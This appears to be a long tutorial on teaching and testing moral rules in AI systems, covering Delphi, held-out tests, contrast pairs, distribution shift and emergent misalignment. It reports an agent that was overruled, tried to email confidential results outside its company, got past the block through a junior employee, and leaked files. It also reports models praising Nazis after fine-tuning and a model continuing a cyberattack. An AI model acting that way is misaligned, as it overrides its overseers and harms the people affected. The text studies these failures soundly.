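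Training on refusals without reasoning worked well against persuasion, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. All 500 training requests were harmful, so the rule "refuse everything" fitted every label. Reasoning about why a request was harmful gave the model some indication of when not to refuse.

CADA's rewards had the same gap. The model lost a point for complying, got nothing for a bare refusal and gained a point for refusing with some reasoning, whatever the reasoning was. A model that refused every request with a few words of explanation would have earned the maximum reward. But the trained model answered 89.1% of harmless requests in a standard test, slightly more than before training. This is probably because training also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour, so its earlier learning helped determine which requests it refused when the rewards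 did not.

### Learning a moral theory from 119 dilemmas

The experiments described so far taught models a developer's standards, whereas *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) tried to teach whole moral theories. An and Du took dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out what each of three theories would recommend. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most good; under deontology, it is the one that fulfils one's duties; and under virtue ethics, it is the one a person of good character would take. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian verdict was to kill him, and the other two theories forbade it.

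For each theory, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained by reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. It earned three points for choosing the action that the theory recommended and lost one for choosing the other. It could also earn up to two points for using words typical of the theory. A wrong choice with the full bonus still scored lower than a right choice with no bonus, at one point against three.

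An and Du then tested the model on 50 dilemmas it hadn't seen. They scored how closely its choices matched each theory compared with the other two, with the three scores adding up to 1.

| Theory taught | Score before training | Best score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | No improvement |

Only the utilitarian result roughly fits the idea that pretraining had already given the model all three theories, so that it only had to find out which one the teacher meant. In that case, the PAC formula would require just 115 random cases for an error rate of 5%. An and Du suggest that the model's existing preference for virtue ethics made further training on it ineffective. This explanation seems incomplete, because a score of 0.586 leaves a lot of room for improvement. The score may be part of the problem.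 Each dilemma has only two options, so at least two of the three theories must agree about it, and choices that fit virtue ethics will often raise another theory's score as well.

The results are probably inflated. An and Du measured performance on the test dilemmas throughout training and reported the best score for each theory, which favours scores that are high by chance. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell. The test dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so they were new to the model but similar in kind. And because the bonus rewarded vocabulary, the experiment can't show whether sound reasoning helped.

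### When a written rule has several readings

A teacher who uses written rules also needs to know whether different readers will apply them the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of them about equality and fair treatment, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

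This standard is strict because one dissenting model is enough for a case to count as disagreement. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would disagree in about half the cases. Even so, a disagreement rate of that size matters when a model uses the rules to label training examples. He and colleagues also found that all five models tended to read most rules broadly, so the disagreement isn't just random noise. A teacher who relies on one such model could get thousands of labels that lean toward a broad reading nobody chose.

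Rewording a rule can reduce the disagreement. One rule tested by He and colleagues required responses to "respect everyone's privacy", along with reputation, property and several other things. They had one model apply it under twelve approaches to interpretation adapted from legal practice. Disagreement averaged 0.345 on a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). When the rule instead said that responses must not infringe on anyone's privacy, the average fell to 0.096.

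Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but there may be one that matters for confidentiality. A hospital that leaves its records in an unlocked room arguably fails to respect its patients' privacy, even if it hasn't yet infringed that privacy. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can become more consistent without coming closer to what its author intended. To find out whether it has come closer, the author has to look at the verdicts the new wording produces, which again means judging cases.

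### What to teach with

Verdicts alone make the most sense when a system will keep handling the same kinds of cases, such as routine requests for records at a general practice. They are also the only option when people agree about a case but can't say why. Even a teacher with good reasons needs examples, because models that learned only the reasons often failed to act on them.

Written rules suit conditions with fairly clear boundaries. A teacher doesn't need hundreds of cases to teach a model that doctors may disclose what the law requires, because the teacher can state this in one sentence. Before relying on the sentence, the teacher can ask several models to apply it to the same cases and check where they disagree.

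Reasons are most useful when the system will face situations that nobody has described, or has to weigh one harm against another. They are also riskier than verdicts, because a mistaken reason can affect many more cases than a mistaken label. If the documents explain that confidentiality exists to protect the hospital's reputation, the model could learn to conceal medical errors from patients, even if every labelled case is correct. In the cheese experiment, the documents gave the model a political outlook that the examples did not require.

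A large developer can spread the work of producing its documents over many rules and models, although it may have to repeat the training when its policies change. An ethics committee with one rule to teach would probably do better to start with reasoned examples, because one person could read 3 million tokens of advice in about four weeks, while 41 million tokens of documents would take about a year. The committee could spend some of the time saved writing cases in which the reasons conflict.

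## Testing whether the intended rule was learned

After training, the teacher wants to know whether the learned rule is the one she meant. The usual check is a held-out test, in which she sets aside some labelled cases before training and then counts how many the trained system gets wrong. This estimates an error rate, but a wrong rule can have a low error rate. For example, the short rule about confidences misjudged only one case in a hundred at the general practice.

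### What a clean run is worth

Suppose the system judges n independent test cases without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the largest value not rejected is about 3/n. Sixty cases without a mistake therefore limit the error rate to 5%, 300 limit it to 1%, and showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. (The earlier figure of 4,606 was for 99% confidence, not the 95% used here.) At an hour per label, the ethics committee would need 75 weeks to label 3,000 cases. A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the committee would then need about 4,700 cases to reach the same conclusion.

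The test labels also have to be right. If the committee mislabels 2% of 3,000 test cases, a perfect system will appear to fail about 60 times.

Like the PAC guarantee, a test with no errors supports conclusions only about cases from the same source. At a quiet practice where the short rule misjudges one case in a thousand, it would pass a 300-case test about 74% of the time, and the teacher would then correctly conclude that its error rate there is below 1%. The same rule would misjudge one case in sixteen at a clinic with an even mix of all the possible cases. The test cases must also be independent, as in training, so three thousand rewordings of thirty stories provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of thirty cases than of three thousand.

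Reusing a test weakens it. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a system, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 300 cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no errors. If the versions make their mistakes on different cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass without error, and the developer will naturally choose that one. Doubling the test to 600 cases would restore the usual confidence, provided that the developer trained all twenty versions before looking at any results. No fixed correction works if the developer reads the failures and retrains until they disappear, because the test cases have then become training cases. Training on cases that merely resemble the test weakens it in a similar way, as the experiments on Claude showed.

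### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, the best-known attempt to learn everyday morality from verdicts. Delphi is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to judge short descriptions such as "helping a friend spread fake news". Its dataset, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined several existing collections of crowdworkers' judgments into about 1.7 million examples, of which 1.39 million were used for training. Most came from one collection of 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations, which the researchers recombined, negated and reworded, so the examples were not all separate decisions.

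Human raters accepted 92.8% of Delphi's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 held-out examples. The figure depends on how many categories the scoring uses. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi was right 80.4% of the time when the options were "good", "bad" and "discretionary", and 94.5% when "good" and "discretionary" counted as the same answer.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, or roughly 1,400. The full set raised accuracy to 93.2%, so a thousand times as many examples only about halved the error. In the noise-free theory, the same increase would have cut the upper bound on the error almost a thousandfold. The remaining errors may concern exceptions that few examples reveal, or the crowdworkers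 may have disagreed too much for any rule to fit their labels, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish these explanations.

Small changes in wording exposed failures that the score did not show. Delphi accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It judged torturing a cat in secret cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. It judged performing genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that absurd and offensive verdicts began circulating on social media soon after the public release, and that a disclaimer was added to the website within days.

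For a more systematic check, the researchers paired 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 statements, and with 6% of those about people's wealth or class. With "should have the right" in place of "have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because "have the right" can describe what the law currently grants. But a user who asks whether poor people have the right to own property probably doesn't expect the answer to depend on the word "should".

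Delphi had passed a test that sounds like this one. The researchers wrote 259 situations that added context to a simple act, such as ignoring a phone call during working hours. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's. The public still found failures, probably because visitors were trying to break the system and thought of contexts its makers had not.

### The critics and the reply

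In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticize the whole project of training systems to make ethical judgments from text, using Delphi as their main example. They consider any such system "unsafe at any accuracy". An early version of the critique appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

A good test score is informative only if the test cases represent the situations that the system will judge. Talat and colleagues don't see how anyone could show that a collection represents all the situations that call for moral judgment. Their objection seems right, and it limits where the 3/n rule is useful. A hospital can sample from last year's requests for records, but there is no comparable source for "everyday morality".

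Talat and colleagues also object to the labels. Some weren't moral verdicts. Delphi, for example, disapproved of drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. The labels also recorded what most crowdworkers thought. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close, and a scale can confirm it, but no comparable measurement exists for moral questions, and majorities can be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues mention hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A system that learned this prejudice there would do well on a test labelled by the same population.

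In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes moral opinion without endorsing it, as the World Values Survey does. They also rejected the argument that conflicting judgments are useless as a basis for ethics. Scientists start from conflicting measurements, and moral philosophers likewise start from conflicting intuitions. The philosophers then revise their intuitions and principles until they fit together, a process called reflective equilibrium.

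The second reply is convincing, although Delphi doesn't do this revising itself. The comparison with a survey is weaker, because a survey might report that 70% of respondents disapprove of something, whereas Delphi printed only "it's wrong". Neither reply deals with the sampling problem.

The 2025 version makes the narrower claim that Delphi predicts the moral judgments of mostly white, educated US participants. It also compares Delphi with newer models. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples in its prompt, while the older GPT-3 scored 82.8% with them. Much of the score therefore seems to depend on knowing what kind of answer the crowdworkers gave.

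Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts on an event, its parts and its paraphrases with ten written moral rules, then discards the verdicts that fit worst with the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions from the public website but fell by 2.0% on held-out Norm Bank examples, so a developer who looked only at the held-out score would have rejected the change.

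### Finding a wrong rule that scores well

Random test cases are an inefficient way to find out which rule a system has learned. At the general practice, a random test would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one on which the short rule and the target rule disagree. A teacher who suspects the short rule can write such a case in a minute. The procedure has four steps:

1. List rival rules that fit the training cases, including crude ones that depend on particular words.
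2. For each rival, write a *contrast pair*, two cases that differ in one respect, and make sure that the rival and the intended rule disagree about at least one of them.
3. Reword the cases and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as names, the order of the sentences or the weather.
4. Record how often the verdict is correct and, separately, how often it stays the same when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes.

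Suppose a patient has blackouts, drives a school bus and refuses to stop. He won't let his doctor tell anyone, the law doesn't require her to, and nothing gentler would work. Under the target rule, she may warn his employer. If we change one fact, so that he retired from driving the bus last year, her silence no longer endangers anyone, so disclosure is wrong.

A system that learned the short rule forbids disclosure in both cases, while one that learned to permit disclosure whenever a story mentions a school bus permits it in both. Each system gets one of the two verdicts right, so each would score 50% if the cases were scored separately, but each scores zero when credit requires getting both right.

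A system could pass both cases even if it has learned to permit disclosure whenever a third party is in danger, including when a gentler remedy exists. Detecting this error requires a third case, in which the man still drives the bus but would accept a desk job that his employer can offer without knowing about the blackouts.

| What the system learned | Still drives, no gentler remedy | Retired | Still drives, desk job available |
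| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target rule | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Consent or legal requirement only | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Consent, legal requirement or any danger to a third party | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Anything that mentions a school bus | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The four rules each produce a different pattern of answers, so three cases are enough to tell them apart. Guarini's cases of killing and letting die served a similar purpose.

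The method has two weaknesses. First, the teacher chose the cases because they were revealing, so they aren't a random sample and the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. A system could pass every contrast pair and still have a high error rate on ordinary requests, so a random test is still necessary. Second, the teacher can test only for rival rules she has thought of. Training a second system on the same cases can help, because wherever the two disagree, at least one is wrong. Inviting strangers to attack the system also helps, as Delphi's makers discovered.

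### Why consistency needs its own score

A system that forbids every disclosure is perfectly consistent but right in less than 19% of the 1,048,576 possible cases. A system can also be usually right but inconsistent. If it has a 90% chance of judging any one wording of a case correctly, and its errors are independent, it will judge five out of five wordings correctly only 59% of the time.

Scoring related cases as a group can lower a model's score substantially. In parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions, a model gets credit only if it judges all four or five nearly identical scenarios in a group correctly. After training on 100 examples from each part, Delphi scored 81.0% on everyday morality, where each scenario counted separately, but 49.6% on questions about duties, which were scored in groups of four. Some of that gap comes from the scoring alone. If errors were independent,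 a model that judged about 84% of single scenarios correctly would get credit for only about half the groups of four.

### Bad smells and pleasant picnics

In some psychology experiments, irrelevant surroundings, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower, affected how willing people were to help others. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in four language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell. They placed each story before an unrelated moral question, and tested the images on two models.

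Compared with no story, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But pleasant stories also lowered the probability for this model, and when unpleasant stories were compared with neutral ones, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points. So a good part of the 30-point drop seems to come from putting any extra text before the question, and less of it from the smell.

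Llama-3.2-3B is also a small model. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four, often showed no statistically significant effect. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling it to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

The stories averaged 941 characters, while the everyday situations taken from the Norm Bank averaged 57, so the distractor was often much longer than the case. Real cases can have a similar imbalance. A patient's file may contain pages about her suffering that have no bearing on whether a doctor may disclose one fact from it. But someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that depends on the question. The patient's distress doesn't affect whether the law requires disclosure, but it can affect whether disclosure would harm her.

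### Pressure in both directions

Users also argue with a system. For example, if it says that a doctor should keep a secret, a user might reply that most doctors would disclose it. Tests of how models respond to such arguments usually measure how often they give in to bad advice, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore added claims that experts or most people preferred one of two answers, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one. They collected 972,000 responses from nine models.

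| | Gave up a right answer under misleading pressure | Corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral questions | 37.1% | 36.8% |

On factual questions, the models followed good advice more often than bad, and the more accurate models tended to be more selective. On moral questions, they followed good and bad advice almost equally often. Asking the models to reason first made them follow both kinds of advice more often, while telling them to judge independently had the opposite effect.

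Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure, but low initial accuracy could also explain the result. Before any pressure, the models answered 50.3% of the moral questions correctly, which is chance level for two options. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" pressure both push it away from an arbitrary answer, so we would expect it to change its answer at similar rates. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although Delphi, a much older system, had scored 81.0% on the everyday questions in the same collection. Something may have gone wrong in converting the questions to two options.

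The models also differed a great deal. Under misleading moral pressure, GPT-4o changed 13.1% of its right answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed 68.2%. Most of the nine models are well behind current ones, but the two-way design is still worth copying, preferably with questions that the system mostly gets right without pressure.

### More decisive, but easier to lead

Consistency is easy to measure, so a developer may be tempted to train for it. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) instead tried to improve moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight competing arguments at a time and judged which were best, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

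| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model learned to sound more confident, using "must" and "should" more often and giving less space to concessions. Its verdicts changed less when the options were reordered, but its judgment did not improve and by some measures got slightly worse. The declines are small and concern one small model.

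This consistency did not carry over to the model's other task, choosing between two arguments. After training, it failed to reach a stable preference 47.3% of the time, up from 33.5%, mostly because its choice depended on which argument came first.

The third row of the table suggests a test that needs no labels. The teacher describes the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checks whether the system supports both narrators. If it tells a nurse that she was right to inform the patient's wife, and tells the patient that the nurse betrayed him, at least one verdict is wrong, and the teacher can detect this without knowing which one.

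### Moral content or the word "morally"?

Contrast pairs show only how a model's verdicts change with its inputs. Researchers can also examine which internal parts of the model affect its verdict and what those parts respond to. A part that affects answers to "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally…" might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or merely to the word "morally".

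Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed morally, by some other standard (prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence), or only in how good a thing was. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally".

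The researchers focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the answer changed. The heads that affected moral verdicts had about as much effect on verdicts by the other standards. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the word "morally" was present, and 0.90 times when it was absent. Disabling these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, compared with 1% to 3% for randomly chosen heads.

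So these models seem to use largely the same machinery to judge a theft and a rude remark. This needn't be a fault, since some psychologists think people do too. The models could also tell the standards apart. When asked which standard a phrase concerned, they favoured the same one as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. But when the researchers removed the information about the standard from eight models, moral verdicts weakened by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. A system can therefore represent the difference between unwise and wrong without relying on it much in its verdicts.

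Liga and colleagues also examined "features", patterns of internal activity that researchers extract automatically and often label by what seems to trigger them. The features that separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to the phrase's content. If a hospital used such a feature to detect breaches of confidence, it might get an alert whenever someone wrote "ethically" but miss a breach described without such words. Anyone who finds a supposedly moral component should test it with contrast pairs too, first changing the content while keeping the cue word, then changing the cue word while keeping the content. The study used short phrases and fairly small models, so larger systems may work differently.

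### Testing what the system does

A system could pass all these tests and still act badly. There is a hint of this in the distractor experiments, where irrelevant, unpleasant stories generally made the models more likely to choose the wrong action themselves, but also more likely to condemn other people's actions.

In a starker example, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 continued a cyberattack although it agreed that this would be harmful. Shaw and colleagues, who ran the distractor experiments, also cite earlier studies that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions express.

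A teacher therefore has to test actions separately. To test confidentiality, the teacher can give the system a mock inbox and invented patient records, let it work, and check what it sends and to whom. The bus driver's case can appear as an email from his employer that doesn't ask about right and wrong. The 3/n rule applies to these trials too, but n must count only the trials, because 3,000 correct verdicts give no upper bound on how often the system will send the wrong letter.

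A system might also behave better when it recognises a test. Its results would then no longer represent its real work, however many trials it passed. Making the mock inbox harder to distinguish from a real one would help more than adding trials.

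## Deciding how far to trust the learned rule in new situations

Once a system is in use, the mix of cases may differ from the mix it was trained and tested on. Computer scientists call this *distribution shift*. It can make a previously sound guarantee fail even though the system has not changed.

### How a new mix breaks a guarantee

Suppose a system has learned the short rule about confidences, which ignores danger to third parties. At the general practice, its error rate is 1% because it misjudges the 1% of cases where only breaking a confidence would protect a third party. A hospital group then installs the system at a forensic psychiatry clinic, where 30% of cases are of this kind, and its error rate rises to 30%.

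The overall error rate is the average of the error rates for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. If a test reports only the overall rate, we can't tell from it how that rate will change when the mix of cases changes. For example, a system that always errs on one kind of case would be wrong every time in a clinic that saw only that kind.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the damage. For any rule h in the hypothesis class,

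ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½D + λ

- ε_new(h) and ε_old(h) are the rule's error rates in the new and old settings. A held-out test can estimate the old one.
- ½D measures how much the cases themselves have changed, ignoring their labels. For any two rules in the class, we can compare how often they disagree in the old setting and in the new one. ½D is the largest such change for any pair.
- λ is the combined error, old plus new, of the single rule in the class that does best across both settings.

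The short rule and the target rule disagree on 1% of cases at the practice and 30% at the clinic, so ½D is at least 29 percentage points. If no other pair of rules has a bigger change in disagreement, ½D is exactly 29 points. If the target rule is also in the class and correct in both places, λ is zero and the limit is 1% + 29% = 30%, which equals the system's actual error at the clinic.

The teacher can estimate D without labels. Roughly, the teacher trains a second program to tell old cases from new ones, and the worse it does, the smaller D is. But the full theorem adds an allowance for error in estimating D from a sample. For a class as flexible as the single-list rules, with 10,000 descriptions from each setting, this allowance is 80 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 4.1 million descriptions from each setting. The bound is therefore more useful for showing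 what can go wrong than for guaranteeing a low error rate in the new setting.

The last term, λ, is harder to estimate. Suppose a clinic has the same mix of cases as the practice, but its ethics committee gives the opposite verdict on 20% of them. D is zero, yet a system that was perfect at the practice is wrong in 20% of the clinic's cases. No rule can match both committees on those cases, so λ is at least 20%. Without labels from the clinic, we can't distinguish this situation from one in which the committees always agree. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable" and notes that measuring it usually requires some labelled cases from the new setting.

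Cleverer training can't get around this. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider learners that have labels only from the old setting. Even if every description would get the same verdict in both settings, these learners aren't guaranteed to succeed unless the two settings also have similar mixes of descriptions and some rule in the class does well in both.

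### Four kinds of novelty

"New situation" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

A change in the proportions of cases, as at the forensic clinic, is the easiest to handle because the teacher can test each kind of case separately. If the system makes no mistakes in 300 cases of danger to a third party and none in 300 other cases, the 3/n rule limits its error to about 1% in each group, and so in any mixture of the two. Reweighting the old training cases, by counting each rare case thirty times because it is thirty times as common at the clinic, looks easier but can be unreliable. 100 cases from the practice contain about one such case, so the result would depend heavily on one label. The *Impossibility Theorems* paper also describes pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on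 the other.

A case may also combine familiar features in a way not seen in training. Trusting the rule there requires an assumption about how features interact. If the learned rule and the target rule each depend on at most four of the twenty features, any disagreement between them depends on at most eight, so if they differ at all, they differ on at least one in 256 of the possible cases. If the learned rule made no mistakes on 766 cases drawn uniformly at random from all possible cases, the teacher could be 95% confident that the two rules agree everywhere, including on combinations nobody has tested. The committee would need 19 weeks to label those cases. However, if the system is a large neural network, its rule may well depend on more than four features.

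Tests on the twenty-question form, however many are run, cannot reveal a problem with something the form leaves out. For example, a fifteen-year-old and a forty-year-old who ask for contraception may have identical forms. The teacher therefore needs a sample of complete files from the new setting, and the committee should judge these files without looking at the form. If the system reads prose, contrast pairs that differ only in the patient's age would also help.

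Finally, the moral concept itself may be unsettled. Suppose a patient's phone sends the hospital data showing that she is probably pregnant, although she has told nobody. Until people decide whether she has confided anything, the case has no correct label. Without correct labels there is no error rate for such cases, so no test can justify trusting the system's verdict on them. A test can still support the more modest claim that the system recognises these cases and hands them over to people. Suitable test cases are those that committee members still disagree about after discussion.

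### When the wrong lesson generalised

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted every training level equally well. This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

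Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model learned the task, producing insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, it gave such harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with never before the training. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this spread of harmful behavior *emergent misalignment*.

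In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They therefore propose that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. This is the counting problem again, since the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users".

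The 20% figure depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect also varies by model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average effect ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models. The training method may have altered less of the model with the smallest average effect. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

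### Explanations and countermeasures

A model may learn the broad lesson because pretraining has already taught it about kinds of people, including reckless ones, and fine-tuning leads it to act like one of them. Nadaf had a model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

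This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one 14-billion-parameter model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also found that training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the educational version, which fits poorly with the idea that intention makes the difference.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) similarly cites a finding that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. But Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods.

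The evidence on prevention is also mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in their model the task and the misalignment kept developing together.

More worryingly, some remedies hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Similarly, after training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat,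 the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when it had to format its answers as code.

Code-like prompts could also trigger misbehaviour in models given further training on 10,000 good examples, and in models trained with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. These remedies still often reduce misbehaviour, even when the trigger is present. But if a hospital's system passes a general test, the hospital can't conclude that a few careless disclosures in the training files did no harm. Those disclosures might affect the system's conduct only when a request resembles the files, as many real requests will.

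### Agents that went too far

The training examples in *emergent misalignment* were bad, but good values can also generalise badly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed current models in simulated workplaces and looked for failures.

In one case close to the running example, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to overstate the safety of a new model. It raised the matter internally, and leadership told it to stop. After the launch, it tried to email confidential results to outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, listed ways a human could get it out, and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies. None of the characters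 had suggested going outside the company.

The concern was legitimate, and medical guidance lets a doctor break a confidence in the public interest. But an agent that sees only part of the situation can be wrong, and it can't undo a disclosure. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a founder hide a suspicious payment and sometimes leaked his files to warn the investors. Refusing to help any further would have avoided both errors.

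These cases show that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. When they ran the first scenario 20 times on each of 13 models, the AI itself sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs, not counting cases in which it got a human to do so. Six models never sent any themselves, but zero disclosures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

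### When good conduct spread

A teacher also wants the learner to generalise beyond the training cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere in the level, so a little variety was enough to separate the two goals. Similarly, training Claude models to give users good ethical advice improved their behaviour as agents.

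The good and bad results may both arise because a model treats examples as evidence about what kind of assistant it should be. Examples of careful advice about a patient's secret could then improve its conduct elsewhere, and examples of careless advice could worsen it. A teacher can't count on only the good effects spreading, but she can apply the lesson of the coins by adding cases that vary the features that have so far always accompanied the right answer.

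### Is the human standard enough?

Shaw and colleagues argue that we shouldn't ask more of machines than of people. Nobody can prove that a human will never do wrong, so they think it is enough if machines "do at least as well as humans". This argument has some merit. If doctors misjudge 4% of disclosures and a system would misjudge 2%, refusing to use the system until it is perfect would harm patients.

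Equal error rates can carry very different risks, depending on whether the errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 clinics each face one case of a new kind. If each clinic's doctor has an independent 1% chance of misjudging it, doctors will misjudge about ten cases. If all the clinics use one system, with a 1% chance of having learned the wrong rule for such cases, the average is also ten. But there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 clinics get it wrong, which would practically never happen with independent doctors.

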